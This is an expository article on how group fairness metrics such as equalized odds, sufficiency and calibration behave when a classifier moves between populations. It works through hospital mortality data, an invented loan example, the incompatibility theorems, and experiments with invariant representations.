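# Stable conditional distributions and group fairness: when fairness metrics survive a change of domain

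## What can shift between domains, and what do the fairness metrics measure?

A classifier is a rule, usually learned by a computer program from past records, that predicts a label for a person, such as "will repay the loan" or "will die in hospital". Group fairness metrics compare, for example, how often the rule accepts or misclassifies members of groups that differ in a sensitive attribute, such as race, sex or age band. Researchers compute these metrics on one population, and *A Comprehensive View of Fairness through Distributional Stability* (Taturyan, Laclau and Clémençon, 2026) points out that the usual definitions assume a single distribution. When an organisation uses the same classifier on another population, the metrics can change. Work on fairness under distribution shift therefore assumes that something stays the same between populations. One common assumption is that people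 with the same features and group membership have the same chance of a positive label in every population.

Hospitals supply a concrete case. Kumar and Rose (2026), in *Data augmentation for the generalizability and transportability of fairness*, trained models to predict which heart-failure patients would die during their stay. They used records from Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston, covering 2011 to 2019, and then tested the models on patients whom Stanford Health Care in California admitted between 2021 and 2024. The four largest groups with a recorded race or ethnicity looked like this at the two sites:

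| Group | Share of stays, Boston | Share of stays, Stanford | Median age, Boston | Median age, Stanford | Died, Boston | Died, Stanford |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| White | 68% | 51% | 77 | 75 | 8% | 5% |
| Black | 17% | 8% | 70 | 62 | 5% | 4% |
| Hispanic/Latino | 4% | 17% | 68 | 64 | 5% | 4% |
| Asian | 2% | 15% | 77 | 74 | 9% | 6% |

Almost everything changed at once. Asian patients' share of stays rose from one in forty to about one in seven, the median age of Black patients was eight years lower at Stanford, and death rates fell by different amounts in different groups.

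X stands for the features the model uses, here age, vital signs, blood tests and medical history. Y is the true label, with Y=1 for a death in hospital. Z is the sensitive attribute, here race and ethnicity; many papers write A or G for it. A domain is a population or setting with its own joint distribution P(X,Z,Y), which describes how often each combination of features, group and label occurs. The source domain supplies the training data (Boston), and the target domain is where the model is used (Stanford).

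### Two ways to split the same distribution

The rules of probability allow a joint distribution to be written as a product of simpler pieces, in more than one order. Two orders matter for fairness:

P(X,Z,Y) = P(X,Z) · P(Y|X,Z)

P(X,Z,Y) = P(Z) · P(Y|Z) · P(X|Y,Z)

Both lines are true of every population, so neither requires an assumption. The claim that one of the pieces is identical in source and target is an assumption.

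Stable labelling is the claim that P(Y|X,Z) is the same in both domains. In the hospital case, a 70-year-old Black patient with given blood results would have the same risk of death in Boston and at Stanford. Stable presentation is the claim that P(X|Y,Z) is the same in both domains. Among the Black patients who die, ages and blood results would have the same distribution at both sites, and likewise among those who survive. In *Fairness Transferability Subject to Bounded Distribution Shift*, Chen, Raab and colleagues (2022) present both claims as the usual ways to restrict how the distribution can shift.

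Stable presentation is most plausible when the label causes the features, as a disease causes symptoms. Asiaee and Aryan (2026), in *Fairness Under Group-Conditional Prior Probability Shift*, describe a hospital that uses a model from 2019. By 2023, an environmental cause has made the disease more common in one group, but sick patients have the same symptoms as before. Stable labelling is more plausible when the outcome follows from the features, as loan repayment follows from income and debts.

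It is tempting to assume both and be safe. Bayes' rule rules that out in nearly every interesting case. For a person with features x in group z,

P(Y=1|x,z) / P(Y=0|x,z) = [P(Y=1|z) / P(Y=0|z)] × [P(x|Y=1,z) / P(x|Y=0,z)]

The left side depends only on labelling, and the last bracket depends only on presentation. The remaining bracket is the group's base rate, P(Y=1|Z), written as odds. If labelling and presentation don't change between domains, the base rate can't change either, provided at least one feature value occurs among both positives and negatives. So a population that satisfies both assumptions can differ from the source only in the sizes of the groups.

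For example, suppose a symptom appears in 80% of sick people and 10% of healthy people. If 10% of a group is sick, a member with the symptom has a 47% chance of having the disease. If 20% is sick and presentation stays the same, the chance rises to 67%, so labelling has changed.

### Names for the shifts

Covariate shift, in the strict sense, means that P(X,Z) changes while P(Y|X,Z) stays fixed. Group prevalence shift means that P(Y|Z) changes, possibly by different amounts in different groups, while P(X|Y,Z) stays fixed. Demographic shift means that the group proportions P(Z) change while P(X,Y|Z) stays fixed. Concept shift, in its original meaning, is a change in P(Y|X,Z). The table matches each shift to the factors of the two products.

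| Shift | Group sizes | Base rates | Presentation | Labelling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Covariate shift | may change | usually change | usually changes | fixed |
| Group prevalence shift | may change | change | fixed | changes |
| Demographic shift | change | fixed | fixed | fixed |
| Concept shift | may change | may change | may change | changes |

Demographic shift is thus the mildest of these shifts and the only one in which stable labelling and stable presentation both hold. It also counts as covariate shift under the strict definition, since P(X,Z) changes when P(Z) does.

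The names used in the literature only partly match those in the table. Barrainkua, Gordaliza and colleagues (2022), in *A Survey on Preserving Fairness Guarantees in Changing Environments*, name a shift after the variable whose marginal distribution changes, so they class a joint change in X and Z under stable labelling as a compound of covariate and demographic shift. They add that most real shifts are compound. Chen and colleagues use "label shift" for what the table lists as group prevalence shift, while Asiaee and Aryan call it "group-conditional prior probability shift". Classical label shift ignores groups. It fixes P(X|Y) and lets P(Y) change, which is the same as group prevalence shift when there is only one group. Taturyan and colleagues use a variant that holds presentation and the overall share of positives fixed but changes how the positives divide between the groups.

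A looser use of "covariate shift", which covers any change in P(X) and does not require P(Y|X,Z) to stay fixed, causes more trouble. *Supervised Algorithmic Fairness in Distribution Shifts* (2024), a survey, uses the term this way and even warns that the relationship between X and Y may no longer hold when covariate shift occurs. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2023) use the same definition in *Algorithmic Fairness Generalization under Covariate and Dependence Shifts Simultaneously*. Their example combines a move from photographs to artworks with "dependence shift", a change in how label and group go together. Most of the men in the source kitchens are not cooking, while most of the men in the target kitchens are. A theorem that relies on stable labelling gives no information about a method's results under this looser kind of covariate shift, and the term alone does not show which sense a paper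 uses.

Even strict definitions differ over whether to condition on Z. *Bridging Distribution Shift and AI Safety* (Liu, Tang and colleagues, 2025) requires P(Y|X) to stay fixed, with no mention of group. This differs from requiring P(Y|X,Z) to stay fixed. Suppose that people in one income bracket repay with probability 0.8 if they belong to group A and 0.4 if they belong to group B. The bracket's overall repayment rate is 0.6 if the groups are equal in size, but 0.5 if there are three B applicants for every A applicant. Moving from the first mix to the second changes P(Y|X) but not P(Y|X,Z), and the predictions of a model without access to Z will be off.

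We cannot tell from the hospital table which shift took place. The lower death rates at Stanford are consistent with stable labelling, because the patients there were younger. They are also consistent with stable presentation and fewer fatal cases, or with better treatment, which would break stable labelling. P(Y|X,Z) can also differ between two hospitals just because they record Y differently. Kumar and Rose read deaths directly from a field in the Boston data, but for Stanford they counted a death if its date fell within the hospital stay.

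### The fairness metrics

Most classifiers first compute a score R, which rises with the estimated chance that Y=1, and then compare R with a threshold to give a yes/no prediction Ŷ. Some fairness metrics use Ŷ and others use R. In the formulas, a and b are any two groups, and all probabilities are for a single domain.

Demographic parity looks only at predictions:

P(Ŷ=1|Z=a) = P(Ŷ=1|Z=b)

Demographic parity requires a classifier to accept the same share of each group. Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016) raise two objections to it in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*. First, a lender could satisfy it by choosing qualified applicants in one group and choosing carelessly in the other, as long as the acceptance rates match. Second, when groups repay at different rates, it rules out even a perfect predictor (Ŷ = Y for everyone).

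Their alternative, equalized odds, brings in the true label:

P(Ŷ=1|Y=y,Z=a) = P(Ŷ=1|Y=y,Z=b), for y=0 and y=1

Among people with the same true label, group membership makes no difference to the chance of a positive prediction. The formula requires groups to have equal true positive rates (the share of real positives that the classifier accepts) when y=1, and equal false positive rates (the share of real negatives that it accepts by mistake) when y=0. The general condition, that the score or prediction is independent of Z given Y, is label-conditional independence, often called separation. Hardt and colleagues note that if a score has this property, so does every yes/no rule that applies a single threshold to it.

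Equality of opportunity keeps only the half of equalized odds that concerns real positives:

P(Ŷ=1|Y=1,Z=a) = P(Ŷ=1|Y=1,Z=b)

Equal opportunity requires that people who would repay have the same chance of getting the loan in either group. It doesn't constrain how people who would default are treated. Hardt and colleagues assumed that Y=1 is the good outcome. In the heart-failure case Y=1 is death, so the same formula compares how reliably the model flags the patients in each group who will die, and the opportunity is presumably extra care.

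The remaining metrics turn the condition around and start from the prediction. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, studied tools that predict reoffending and showed that several criteria then in use cannot all hold when base rates differ between groups. Predictive parity, which later authors trace to that work, is

P(Y=1|Ŷ=1,Z=a) = P(Y=1|Ŷ=1,Z=b)

In each group, the same share of the people the classifier accepts are actually positive. This share is the precision, or positive predictive value.

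Sufficiency makes a similar comparison at every value of the score:

P(Y=1|R=r,Z=a) = P(Y=1|R=r,Z=b), for every r

A given score means the same risk in every group. It need not be the risk that the number suggests: if everyone with a score of 0.7 has a 50% chance of repaying, whatever their group, sufficiency holds. Calibration within groups closes that gap:

P(Y=1|R=r,Z=z) = r, for every r and every group z

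Calibration within groups means that, among members of any group with a score of 0.7, 70% are positives, and likewise for every other score. It therefore implies sufficiency, but neither guarantees predictive parity once a threshold turns scores into decisions. Suppose the threshold is 0.5, the accepted members of group A all score 0.6, and those of group B all score 0.9. Even if the scores are perfectly calibrated, precision is 0.6 in group A and 0.9 in group B.

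Real classifiers rarely achieve exact equality, so papers report a gap, which they measure in different ways. Barrainkua and colleagues require each difference to be within some tolerance. Chen and colleagues add up the differences over both labels and all ordered pairs of groups. If two groups' true positive rates differ by 0.10 and their false positive rates differ by 0.05, the smallest tolerance the classifier satisfies is 0.10, while the sum is 0.30 because each difference is counted twice. Comparing equalized-odds violations across papers therefore requires checking how each was calculated.

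### Comparing domains and comparing groups

Stable labelling and label-conditional independence are easy to mistake for each other, because both involve a conditional probability with Y and Z in it. Written out, they have little in common:

Stable labelling: P(Y|X,Z) in the source = P(Y|X,Z) in the target

Label-conditional independence: P(Ŷ|Y,Z=a) = P(Ŷ|Y,Z=b) within one domain

Stable labelling compares the probability of the label across two domains, within the same group. It is a claim about the world, so whether it is true doesn't depend on any classifier. Label-conditional independence is a property of a particular classifier. It conditions on the label and compares two groups within the same domain.

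A simulation by Kumar and Rose has stable labelling, but nothing in it makes any classifier's error rates equal across groups. They gave each person five features and drew the label with probability σ(β·x), where x is the list of features, β is a list of weights and σ is the logistic function, which maps any number to between 0 and 1. Each group had its own β. Between training and test they shifted the average of the continuous features and changed the group proportions, but kept each group's β fixed. Stable labelling therefore holds by construction, even if the weights differ between groups so that identical features imply different risks. Equalized odds does not imply stable labelling either. If a lender's approvals satisfy equalized odds in one city, the lender has learned nothing about whether applicants in another city repay at the same rates given their features.

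Part of the confusion has an understandable source. Methods for coping with shift often look for a representation Phi(X), a summary of the features that the model computes before it predicts, such that P(Y|Phi(X)) is the same in every domain. Liu and colleagues observe that replacing "domain" with "group" turns this condition into a fairness criterion, namely sufficiency. They pair separation with a form of label shift instead, so even after the substitution, stable labelling does not correspond to equalized odds.

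### A loan example

A small invented population makes it possible to check all of this by counting. A lender has 300 applicants from group A and 300 from group B. In each group the applicants spread evenly over three score bands, L, M and H, and their chances of repaying are 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8. The lender accepts band H and rejects everybody else. Each group then looks like this at the source:

| Band | Applicants | Repay | Default | Decision |
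|---|---|---|---|---|
| L | 100 | 20 | 80 | reject |
| M | 100 | 50 | 50 | reject |
| H | 100 | 80 | 20 | accept |
| Total | 300 | 150 | 150 | 100 accepted |

Here X is the band, and Y=1 means the applicant repays. The base rate is 150 out of 300, or 0.5. The lender accepts 80 of the 150 applicants who would repay, a true positive rate of 0.533, and 20 of the 150 who would default, a false positive rate of 0.133. The acceptance rate is 100 out of 300, or 0.333, and the precision is 80 out of 100, or 0.8.

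Because these figures are the same for A and B, the rule satisfies demographic parity, equalized odds, equality of opportunity and predictive parity. If the lender uses the repayment chance as the score, the score is calibrated in both groups, so sufficiency holds too. Label-conditional independence holds for both the score and the decision, because in both groups repayers are split 20, 50 and 80 across the bands, and defaulters 80, 50 and 20.

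The agreement depends on each band having the same repayment chance in A as in B, and on both groups having the same distribution over the bands. If the lender opens a branch in another city, the bands would keep their repayment chances of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8 under stable labelling. But each group's distribution over the bands could still change, which is enough to change some of the metrics.

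## Within one population, when can predictions be independent of group given the true label?

Groups A and B in the loan example matched in every respect, which real groups rarely do. We first consider when label-conditional independence can hold within one city, before asking whether it still holds in another.

Treating the groups themselves as domains makes this easier to see. Stable labelling then becomes the claim that A and B have the same P(Y|X), and stable presentation the claim that they have the same P(X|Y). Two of the fairness conditions on a score R take the same form:

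Sufficiency: P(Y|R) is the same in every group

Label-conditional independence: P(R|Y) is the same in every group

Invariant risk minimization, a training method for data from several environments, is designed to achieve a condition of the first kind by finding a representation Phi(X) on which one classifier is optimal in every environment. Under squared error, the optimal classifier in each environment returns the average of Y given Phi(X), which for a yes/no label is the probability that Y=1. So if one classifier is optimal in every environment, P(Y|Phi(X)) is the same in all of them. With groups in place of environments, this is the condition that Liu and colleagues equate with sufficiency. Training for this invariance across groups is therefore the wrong way to seek equal error rates, which call for methods that align P(Phi(X)|Y).

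### Four ways in which groups can differ

Pfohl, Harris and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness*, worked out which invariance to expect from a good model. Their main analysis assumes data without selection bias and concerns the Bayes-optimal predictor, which returns the true probability of Y given its inputs. It distinguishes models that use only X from models that also use Z. The table lists four simple ways groups can differ. Its last four columns show whether the structure guarantees each condition for the Bayes-optimal predictor.

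| Difference between groups | What differs | What the groups share | Sufficiency, using X | Sufficiency, using X and Z | Label-conditional independence, using X | Label-conditional independence, using X and Z |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Covariate | P(X) | P(Y\|X) | yes | yes | no | no |
| Outcome | P(Y\|X) | P(X) | no | yes | no | no |
| Label | P(Y) | P(X\|Y) | no | yes | yes | no |
| Presentation | P(X\|Y) | P(Y) | no | yes | no | no |

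Label-conditional independence gets a single "yes". The groups must share P(X|Y), and the model must not use Z.

The loan example shows why. Suppose group A stays the same and group B changes in one of the four ways. B still has 300 applicants, and the lender still accepts only applicants in band H.

| Group | Applicants in L, M, H | Repayers in L, M, H | Base rate | True positive rate | False positive rate | Precision |
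|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, unchanged | 100, 100, 100 | 20, 50, 80 | 0.50 | 0.533 | 0.133 | 0.80 |
| B, covariate difference | 150, 100, 50 | 30, 50, 40 | 0.40 | 0.333 | 0.056 | 0.80 |
| B, outcome difference | 100, 100, 100 | 10, 40, 70 | 0.40 | 0.583 | 0.167 | 0.70 |
| B, label difference | 130, 100, 70 | 10, 25, 40 | 0.25 | 0.533 | 0.133 | 0.57 |
| B, presentation difference | 90, 120, 90 | 30, 60, 60 | 0.50 | 0.400 | 0.200 | 0.67 |

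With a covariate difference, applicants in the same band have the same chance of repaying, whichever group they are in, so a score equal to that chance satisfies sufficiency, and adding Z would not change the score. But a larger share of B's applicants are in the low bands, and so are a larger share of its repayers. Only 40 of B's 120 repayers are in band H, against 80 of A's 150. A reliable borrower from B therefore has a much lower chance of a loan than one from A, even though the lender treats applicants in the same band alike.

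With an outcome difference, people in the same band have different repayment chances depending on their group. In band H, the chance is 0.8 in A and 0.7 in B. A score that ignores Z assigns both groups the average, 0.75, so sufficiency fails. Adding Z to the inputs restores sufficiency, but the error rates of the band-H rule still differ between the groups.

The label difference is the exception. In both groups, repayers are spread over the bands in the ratio 2:5:8 and defaulters in the ratio 8:5:2. Any rule that uses only the band therefore accepts the same share of repayers from each group, and the same share of defaulters. In general, if X carries no information about Z once Y is fixed, then no function of X does either, however well or badly it predicts Y.

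This independence requires the model to ignore group membership, Z. A lender that uses Z will see that applicants in band H repay 80% of the time in group A but only 57% of the time in group B. If the lender approves only applicants with at least a 60% chance of repaying, the true positive rate stays at 0.533 in A but falls to zero in B.

Equal base rates do not guarantee that predictions are independent of group given the true label, as the presentation difference shows. Half of each group repays, but B's repayers and defaulters are harder to tell apart by band, so B has the lower true positive rate and the higher false positive rate.

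A "no" in the first table means that the structure does not guarantee equal error rates across groups, though they could still be equal by coincidence. When several differences combine, as they usually do, the structure guarantees only sufficiency, and only for a predictor that uses both X and Z.

### How often do groups share P(X|Y)?

One way to test whether groups share P(X|Y) is to train a second model, called a probe, to predict group among people with the same label. If it does better than chance, the groups don't share P(X|Y). Parikh, Petersen and colleagues (2026), in *Is Invariance All You Need for Algorithmic Fairness?*, ran probes on the internal representations of ordinary models. They measured performance by AUROC, the chance that a model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one (0.5 is guessing). On chest X-rays, the probes predicted sex among patients with the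 same diagnosis with an AUROC of 0.98. On Adult, a US census dataset whose features include marital status and family relationship, the AUROC was 0.99. It was lowest on a Taiwanese credit dataset, at 0.62. The researchers had first removed half of the positives from the group with the lower base rate, but they did so at random, which doesn't change either group's P(X|Y). None of the seven tasks fits the pure label difference, although Taiwan comes closest.

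Pfohl and colleagues checked the other shared factor, P(Y|X), on two tasks from the American Community Survey, with groups defined by race and ethnicity. For predicting who has public health insurance, adding Z improved performance for nearly every group, and a model without Z violated sufficiency for nearly every group. For predicting income above $50,000, adding Z helped less, and the model without Z clearly violated sufficiency only for the group recorded as "Other". Fitting a separate model to each group removed that violation, but adding Z as a feature did not. The researchers suspect that the single model fitted this small group poorly.

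Pfohl and colleagues also propose a way to diagnose unequal performance. An evaluator reweights the whole population so that its distribution of X matches one group's, and compares the reweighted performance with the group's own. If the difference disappears, the group's distribution of X accounts for it. Reweighting by Y tests for a label difference in the same way. Pfohl and colleagues acknowledge that under a covariate difference, a very poor model that ignores Z passes the test as easily as the best one.

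They conclude that equal performance across groups is an unreliable measure of fairness when the data reflect real disparities, because even an optimal model would usually perform unequally. This assumes that the goal is accurate prediction for every group. Someone who thinks that reliable borrowers in B deserve the same chance of a loan as those in A can accept the mathematics and conclude instead that an optimal predictor is not good enough.

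### Why good predictors satisfy sufficiency instead

Let R be the optimal score, the true probability of Y=1 given X and Z. Everyone in group z with score r has true probability r, so the share of positives among them is also r. That is, P(Y=1|R=r,Z=z) = r for every group. The optimal score is therefore calibrated within groups, and so satisfies sufficiency, without a fairness constraint.

Liu, Simchowitz and Hardt (2018), in *The implicit fairness criterion of unconstrained learning*, extended this to scores that are merely close to optimal. Their measure of closeness is excess risk, the amount by which a model's average loss exceeds that of the optimal score with access to X and Z. Their sufficiency gap is the average distance between P(Y=1|R) and P(Y=1|R,Z). Under squared error they proved that

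sufficiency gap ≤ 4 × √(excess risk)

An excess risk of 0.0001 keeps the average gap below 0.04, but an excess risk of 0.01 only keeps it below 0.4, which guarantees very little. For a single group, the bound is 2 × √(excess risk / the group's share of the population). At an excess risk of 0.0001, a group that makes up 4% of the population therefore has a bound of 0.1, compared with 0.04 for the average. In some constructed cases, no learning algorithm can improve on the square-root dependence on excess risk.

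A model without Z can have excess risk that no amount of data removes. Under squared error, this irreducible part equals the variance between groups of the true probability at a given X, averaged over the population. In the outcome-difference example, the two groups' repayment chances differ by 0.1 in every band. The variance is 0.0025 and the bound is 0.2, while the actual sufficiency gap is 0.05.

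For label-conditional independence the bound runs the other way. The separation gap measures how far a group's average score, among people with a given label, lies from the average for everyone with that label. For the optimal score,

separation gap ≥ [average Var(Y|X,Z) / Var(Y)] × average |P(Y=1|Z) − P(Y=1)|

The first factor is the share of the variation in Y that the features and group leave unexplained, and the second is the spread of the base rates. In the covariate-difference example the factors are 0.77 and 0.05, so the gap must be at least 0.038, and counting gives exactly that. The same bound applies to a model that is close to optimal, minus a term that shrinks as the model's excess risk falls. So when base rates differ and the outcome is uncertain, better training cannot close the gap.

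The 2018 experiments of Liu, Simchowitz and Hardt fit the theory. They trained logistic regressions on Adult, a dataset of 48,842 people, to predict who earns more than $50,000 a year. With more training data, the sufficiency gap fell, almost to zero for race, while the separation gap stayed well above zero. Leaving out race and sex made calibration only slightly worse, though the 2025 insurance results of Pfohl and colleagues show that this doesn't hold for every task. Liu and colleagues also point out that satisfying sufficiency doesn't make a score good, since a score that gives everyone their group's base rate satisfies it perfectly.

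### The incompatibility theorems

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016) proved in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* that risk scores can meet three fairness requirements at once only if the groups have equal base rates or the features allow perfect prediction. The requirements are that scores are calibrated within each group, that the average score among positives is the same in every group, and that the average score among negatives is also the same in every group.

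The proof is short. Let x be the average score of negatives, y the average score of positives, and p a group's base rate. Calibration makes the group's average score equal to its base rate, so

(1 − p)·x + p·y = p

If the score satisfies the other two requirements, x and y are the same in both groups. For a group with p = 0.5 the equation becomes x + y = 1, and for a group with p = 0.25 it becomes 3x + y = 1. The only solution to both is x = 0 and y = 1, which is perfect prediction. If the base rates are equal, the two equations are the same and have other solutions. Kleinberg and colleagues also proved that a score can nearly meet all three requirements only if the base rates are nearly equal or prediction is nearly perfect.

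Chouldechova worked with yes/no decisions. In a group with base rate p, true positives make up a share p × TPR of the group, where TPR is the true positive rate, and false positives make up (1 − p) × FPR. With precision written as PPV, the ratio of false to true positives is (1 − PPV)/PPV. Setting the two expressions for this ratio equal and solving for FPR gives

FPR = [p/(1 − p)] × [(1 − PPV)/PPV] × TPR

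If two groups have the same precision, strictly between 0 and 1, and the same nonzero true positive rate, then the ratio of their false positive rates equals the ratio of their base-rate odds, p/(1 − p).

The data that prompted this work came from COMPAS, a commercial tool that scores a defendant's risk of reoffending. ProPublica found that, among defendants in Broward County, Florida, who did not reoffend, Black defendants were nearly twice as likely as white defendants to have a high-risk score. Defenders of the tool answered that a given score meant the same risk in both groups. In Chouldechova's analysis of the data, 51% of the Black defendants and 39% of the white defendants reoffended within two years. The false positive rates were 45% and 23%, and the true positive rates were 72% and 52%. These figures imply similar precisions of 62% and 59%. If the tool had achieved a precision of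 60% and a true positive rate of 65% in both groups, the false positive rates would still have been 45% and 28% by the identity. The different base rates alone would therefore have produced a sizeable gap, though a smaller one than the data show.

### Ways around the theorems

When base rates are equal, the three requirements are compatible but can still be hard to meet. In the presentation-difference example, half of each group repays. Yet if the lender scores applicants by their true chance of repaying, given their features and group, the average score among repayers is 0.62 in A and 0.53 in B. Giving everybody the same score is certain to meet all three requirements, but it doesn't help the lender choose borrowers. Perfect prediction also meets them, but few outcomes that matter are fully predictable.

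The two theorems leave a less obvious gap, because decisions based on a calibrated score can satisfy equalized odds even when base rates differ. In the label-difference example, the lender could score each applicant by the true repayment chance for that band and group. The scores would be 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8 in A, and 0.08, 0.25 and 0.57 in B, which makes them calibrated within each group. A single threshold of 0.55 then accepts only band H in both groups, so each group has a true positive rate of 0.533 and a false positive rate of 0.133.

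Neither theorem rules this out. The theorem of Kleinberg and colleagues concerns average scores, which differ here, with repayers averaging 0.62 in A and 0.40 in B. Chouldechova's identity rules it out only if precision is equal after thresholding, but precision is 0.80 in A and 0.57 in B. Chouldechova's paper assumes that a sufficient score gives equal precision, which isn't always true. The independence is fragile, however, since at a threshold of 0.6 nobody in B gets a loan.

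If we require neither calibration nor equal precision, more predictors can be independent of group given the true label. A lender who accepts everyone, accepts nobody, or decides by coin toss has equal true positive rates and equal false positive rates across groups, because the decision ignores everything about the applicant. Hardt and colleagues showed how to get equalized odds with decisions that are better than chance. Their method leaves the trained model unchanged and adjusts its decisions afterwards, using a separate threshold for each group and randomizing some decisions when thresholds alone are not enough.

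In the covariate-difference example, the lender first works out which pairs of false and true positive rates each group's scores can reach. Accepting band H gives A the pair (0.133, 0.533) and B the pair (0.056, 0.333), and lotteries reach the points in between. The lender then picks a pair that both groups can reach, such as (0.10, 0.40). For A, this means accepting a random 75 of the 100 applicants in band H. For B, it means accepting all 50 applicants in band H and a random 16 of the 100 in band M.

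| | Accepted | Repay | Default | True positive rate | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, after adjustment | 75 | 60 | 15 | 60/150 = 0.40 | 15/150 = 0.10 |
| B, after adjustment | 66 | 48 | 18 | 48/120 = 0.40 | 18/180 = 0.10 |

The rule now satisfies equalized odds, but across both groups the lender makes 108 good loans and 33 bad ones, compared with 120 good and 30 bad before. The lottery turns away 25 people from A who each have an 80% chance of repaying, while 16 people from B who each have a 50% chance get loans. Using group membership this way may be illegal in some settings, and finding the right lottery requires labelled data from each group.

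### What enforcing independence costs

Many researchers try to build fairness into the representation Phi(X) instead of adjusting decisions. Parikh and colleagues distinguish two versions of this idea. Marginal invariance requires Phi(X) to have the same distribution in every group, while class-conditional invariance requires this only among people with the same label. A prediction that depends only on Phi(X) inherits any independence from group that Phi(X) has, so marginal invariance implies demographic parity, and class-conditional invariance implies label-conditional independence, including equalized odds.

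Marginal invariance has a price that no training method can avoid when base rates differ. Suppose a classifier accepts a share s of a group whose base rate is π. If s is larger than π, at least s − π of the group are false positives, and if s is smaller, at least π − s are false negatives. Demographic parity makes s the same in both groups, so their error rates satisfy

e0 + e1 ≥ |π0 − π1|

If two groups with base rates of 0.5 and 0.25 receive positive predictions at the same rate, their error rates add up to at least 0.25, and all of that error may fall on one group. Class-conditional invariance imposes no such minimum, because a perfect classifier satisfies it.

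Parikh and colleagues ran experiments on five tabular datasets and two diagnoses from CheXpert, a collection of chest X-rays. The tabular tasks were predicting income (Adult), occupation (the Dutch census), neighbourhood violent crime (Communities and Crime), credit default (Taiwan) and reoffending (COMPAS). They varied the base-rate gap by removing positives from the group that had fewer of them. For alignment, they used fair normalizing flows, which estimates each group's data distribution and trains the representation so that these distributions match. They did 1,800 training runs on the tabular data and 60 on the X-rays, where they also tried other alignment methods.

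The table gives their main results, after they removed half of the positives from the group with the lower base rate. "Ordinary" is a model with no alignment, and each figure is an average over three runs.

| Task | AUROC: ordinary | AUROC: marginal | AUROC: class-conditional | Equalized odds gap: ordinary | Equalized odds gap: marginal | Equalized odds gap: class-conditional |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
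| Adult | 0.89 | 0.79 | 0.86 | 0.28 | 0.40 | 0.08 |
| Dutch census | 0.90 | 0.71 | 0.89 | 0.05 | 0.31 | 0.03 |
| Communities and Crime | 0.85 | 0.67 | 0.85 | 0.20 | 0.28 | 0.28 |
| Taiwan credit | 0.75 | 0.68 | 0.75 | 0.08 | 0.14 | 0.01 |
| COMPAS | 0.71 | 0.64 | 0.69 | 0.15 | 0.11 | 0.04 |
| X-ray, edema | 0.84 | 0.83 | 0.83 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.02 |
| X-ray, cardiomegaly | 0.85 | 0.84 | 0.84 | 0.09 | 0.05 | 0.01 |

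Marginal alignment cut the demographic parity gap to 0.05 or less on every task, as intended. It also lowered AUROC by 0.07 to 0.19 on the tabular data. It widened the equalized odds gap on four tasks, most of all on the Dutch census, where the ordinary model had been nearly fair by this measure, but narrowed it on COMPAS and both X-ray tasks. So removing demographic information "can create new bias", as the paper's subtitle puts it, but did not do so on every task.

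The size of the gap also depends on the threshold. The figures above use the threshold that best separates positives from negatives on validation data. At a threshold of 0.5, the marginally aligned model's gap on Adult is 0.06 instead of 0.40, because the model then predicts few positives in either group. On the Dutch census the gap remains large, at 0.22.

Class-conditional alignment looks much better. It narrowed the equalized odds gap on six of the seven tasks and lowered AUROC by at most 0.03. The exception was Communities and Crime, where the gap grew from 0.20 to 0.28. That dataset has only 1,994 communities, 400 of them in the test set, and the gap after alignment varied between runs with a standard deviation of 0.16. This result shows that a method can fail to achieve the intended invariance when there is little data. It doesn't contradict the mathematics, which concerns exact invariance.

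The paper's run-by-run listing for the same condition gives larger class-conditional gaps than the main table, which is another reason for caution about the good results. The gaps in the listing are 0.41, 0.41 and 0.48 on Adult, compared with 0.08 in the main table, and 0.12 on COMPAS, compared with 0.04. The listed runs seem to come from models with weaker alignment, since probes on Adult could still recover sex within a label with an AUROC of about 0.8, compared with 0.55 in the main table. If so, partial alignment can leave the gap as wide as before or wider, and users need to check how much group information is left.

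Calibration also got worse, as the theorems suggest it would. With class-conditional alignment, the difference in precision between the groups rose from 0.18 to 0.40 on Adult and from 0.08 to 0.13 for edema. Parikh and colleagues tried a milder constraint on the Dutch census, training a model to match only the average score of each label across groups, which is what Kleinberg and colleagues require of positives and negatives. The averages matched almost exactly, but the equalized odds gap stayed between 0.05 and 0.08, and calibration still got worse at the stronger settings. The gap can remain because score distributions with equal averages can still differ in the share of scores above a threshold.

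### Severity, and the case for invariance

A yes/no label can hide differences that matter. Parikh and colleagues give the example of a disease whose severity differs between groups. If 50 of every 100 sick patients in group A are severe cases, but only 20 of every 100 in group B, class-conditional invariance still requires each value of the representation to be equally common among the sick patients of both groups. If exactly A's 50 severe cases have the value "high", then 50 of B's sick patients must have it too, and at least 30 of them are mild cases. A doctor who reads "high" as "severe" would be right about all of these patients in A but at most 40% of them in B. The only alternative is to drop severity from the representation, which leaves the doctor without that information for either group. Equalized odds does not detect the difference in severity, because all these patients have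 Y=1.

The objection is strongest when presentation differs between groups for medical reasons. It is weaker when the difference comes from how an institution collected the data, for example if one group's records have many gaps, because forcing the representations to match then discards an artefact. Telling these cases apart requires examining the features, since neither the error rates nor the probes can distinguish them.

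A practical argument for fair representations is that their benefits can carry over to later models, whereas post-processing corrects only one model's decisions, and the correction is lost when someone trains another model on the same features. In *Deep Fair Learning*, Shi, Xiao and colleagues (2025) train a representation and a predictor together, with a penalty on the statistical dependence between the representation and Z, either overall or within each label. If the dependence is exactly zero, every later predictor that uses only the representation satisfies the same independence condition. For small but non-zero dependence, they prove bounds on the disparity of later predictors of limited complexity. In their experiments on tables, text and images, the fairness gains largely remained when they replaced the predictor with a newly trained one.

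Shen, Wong and Kankanhalli (2021), in *Fair Representation*, consider a data owner who sells a dataset without knowing what buyers will predict. The owner cannot align groups within labels that don't exist yet, so only marginal invariance is available. This is a reason to prefer marginal to class-conditional invariance, although Parikh and colleagues see none. They do allow a similar exception for target data without labels.

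Marginal invariance alone does not guarantee such an owner equalized odds. Suppose the representation is a single bit, equal to 1 for half of each group, that always matches the label in group A and is always the opposite in group B. The bit is independent of group membership, yet a buyer who uses it as the prediction gets every case right in A and every case wrong in B. Shen and colleagues therefore also require the representation to predict the label well across the whole population, which this bit does not. They prove that when a representation nearly meets both requirements, seven measures of group unfairness are all small, including the equalized odds gap, though no representation can meet both perfectly when base rates differ.

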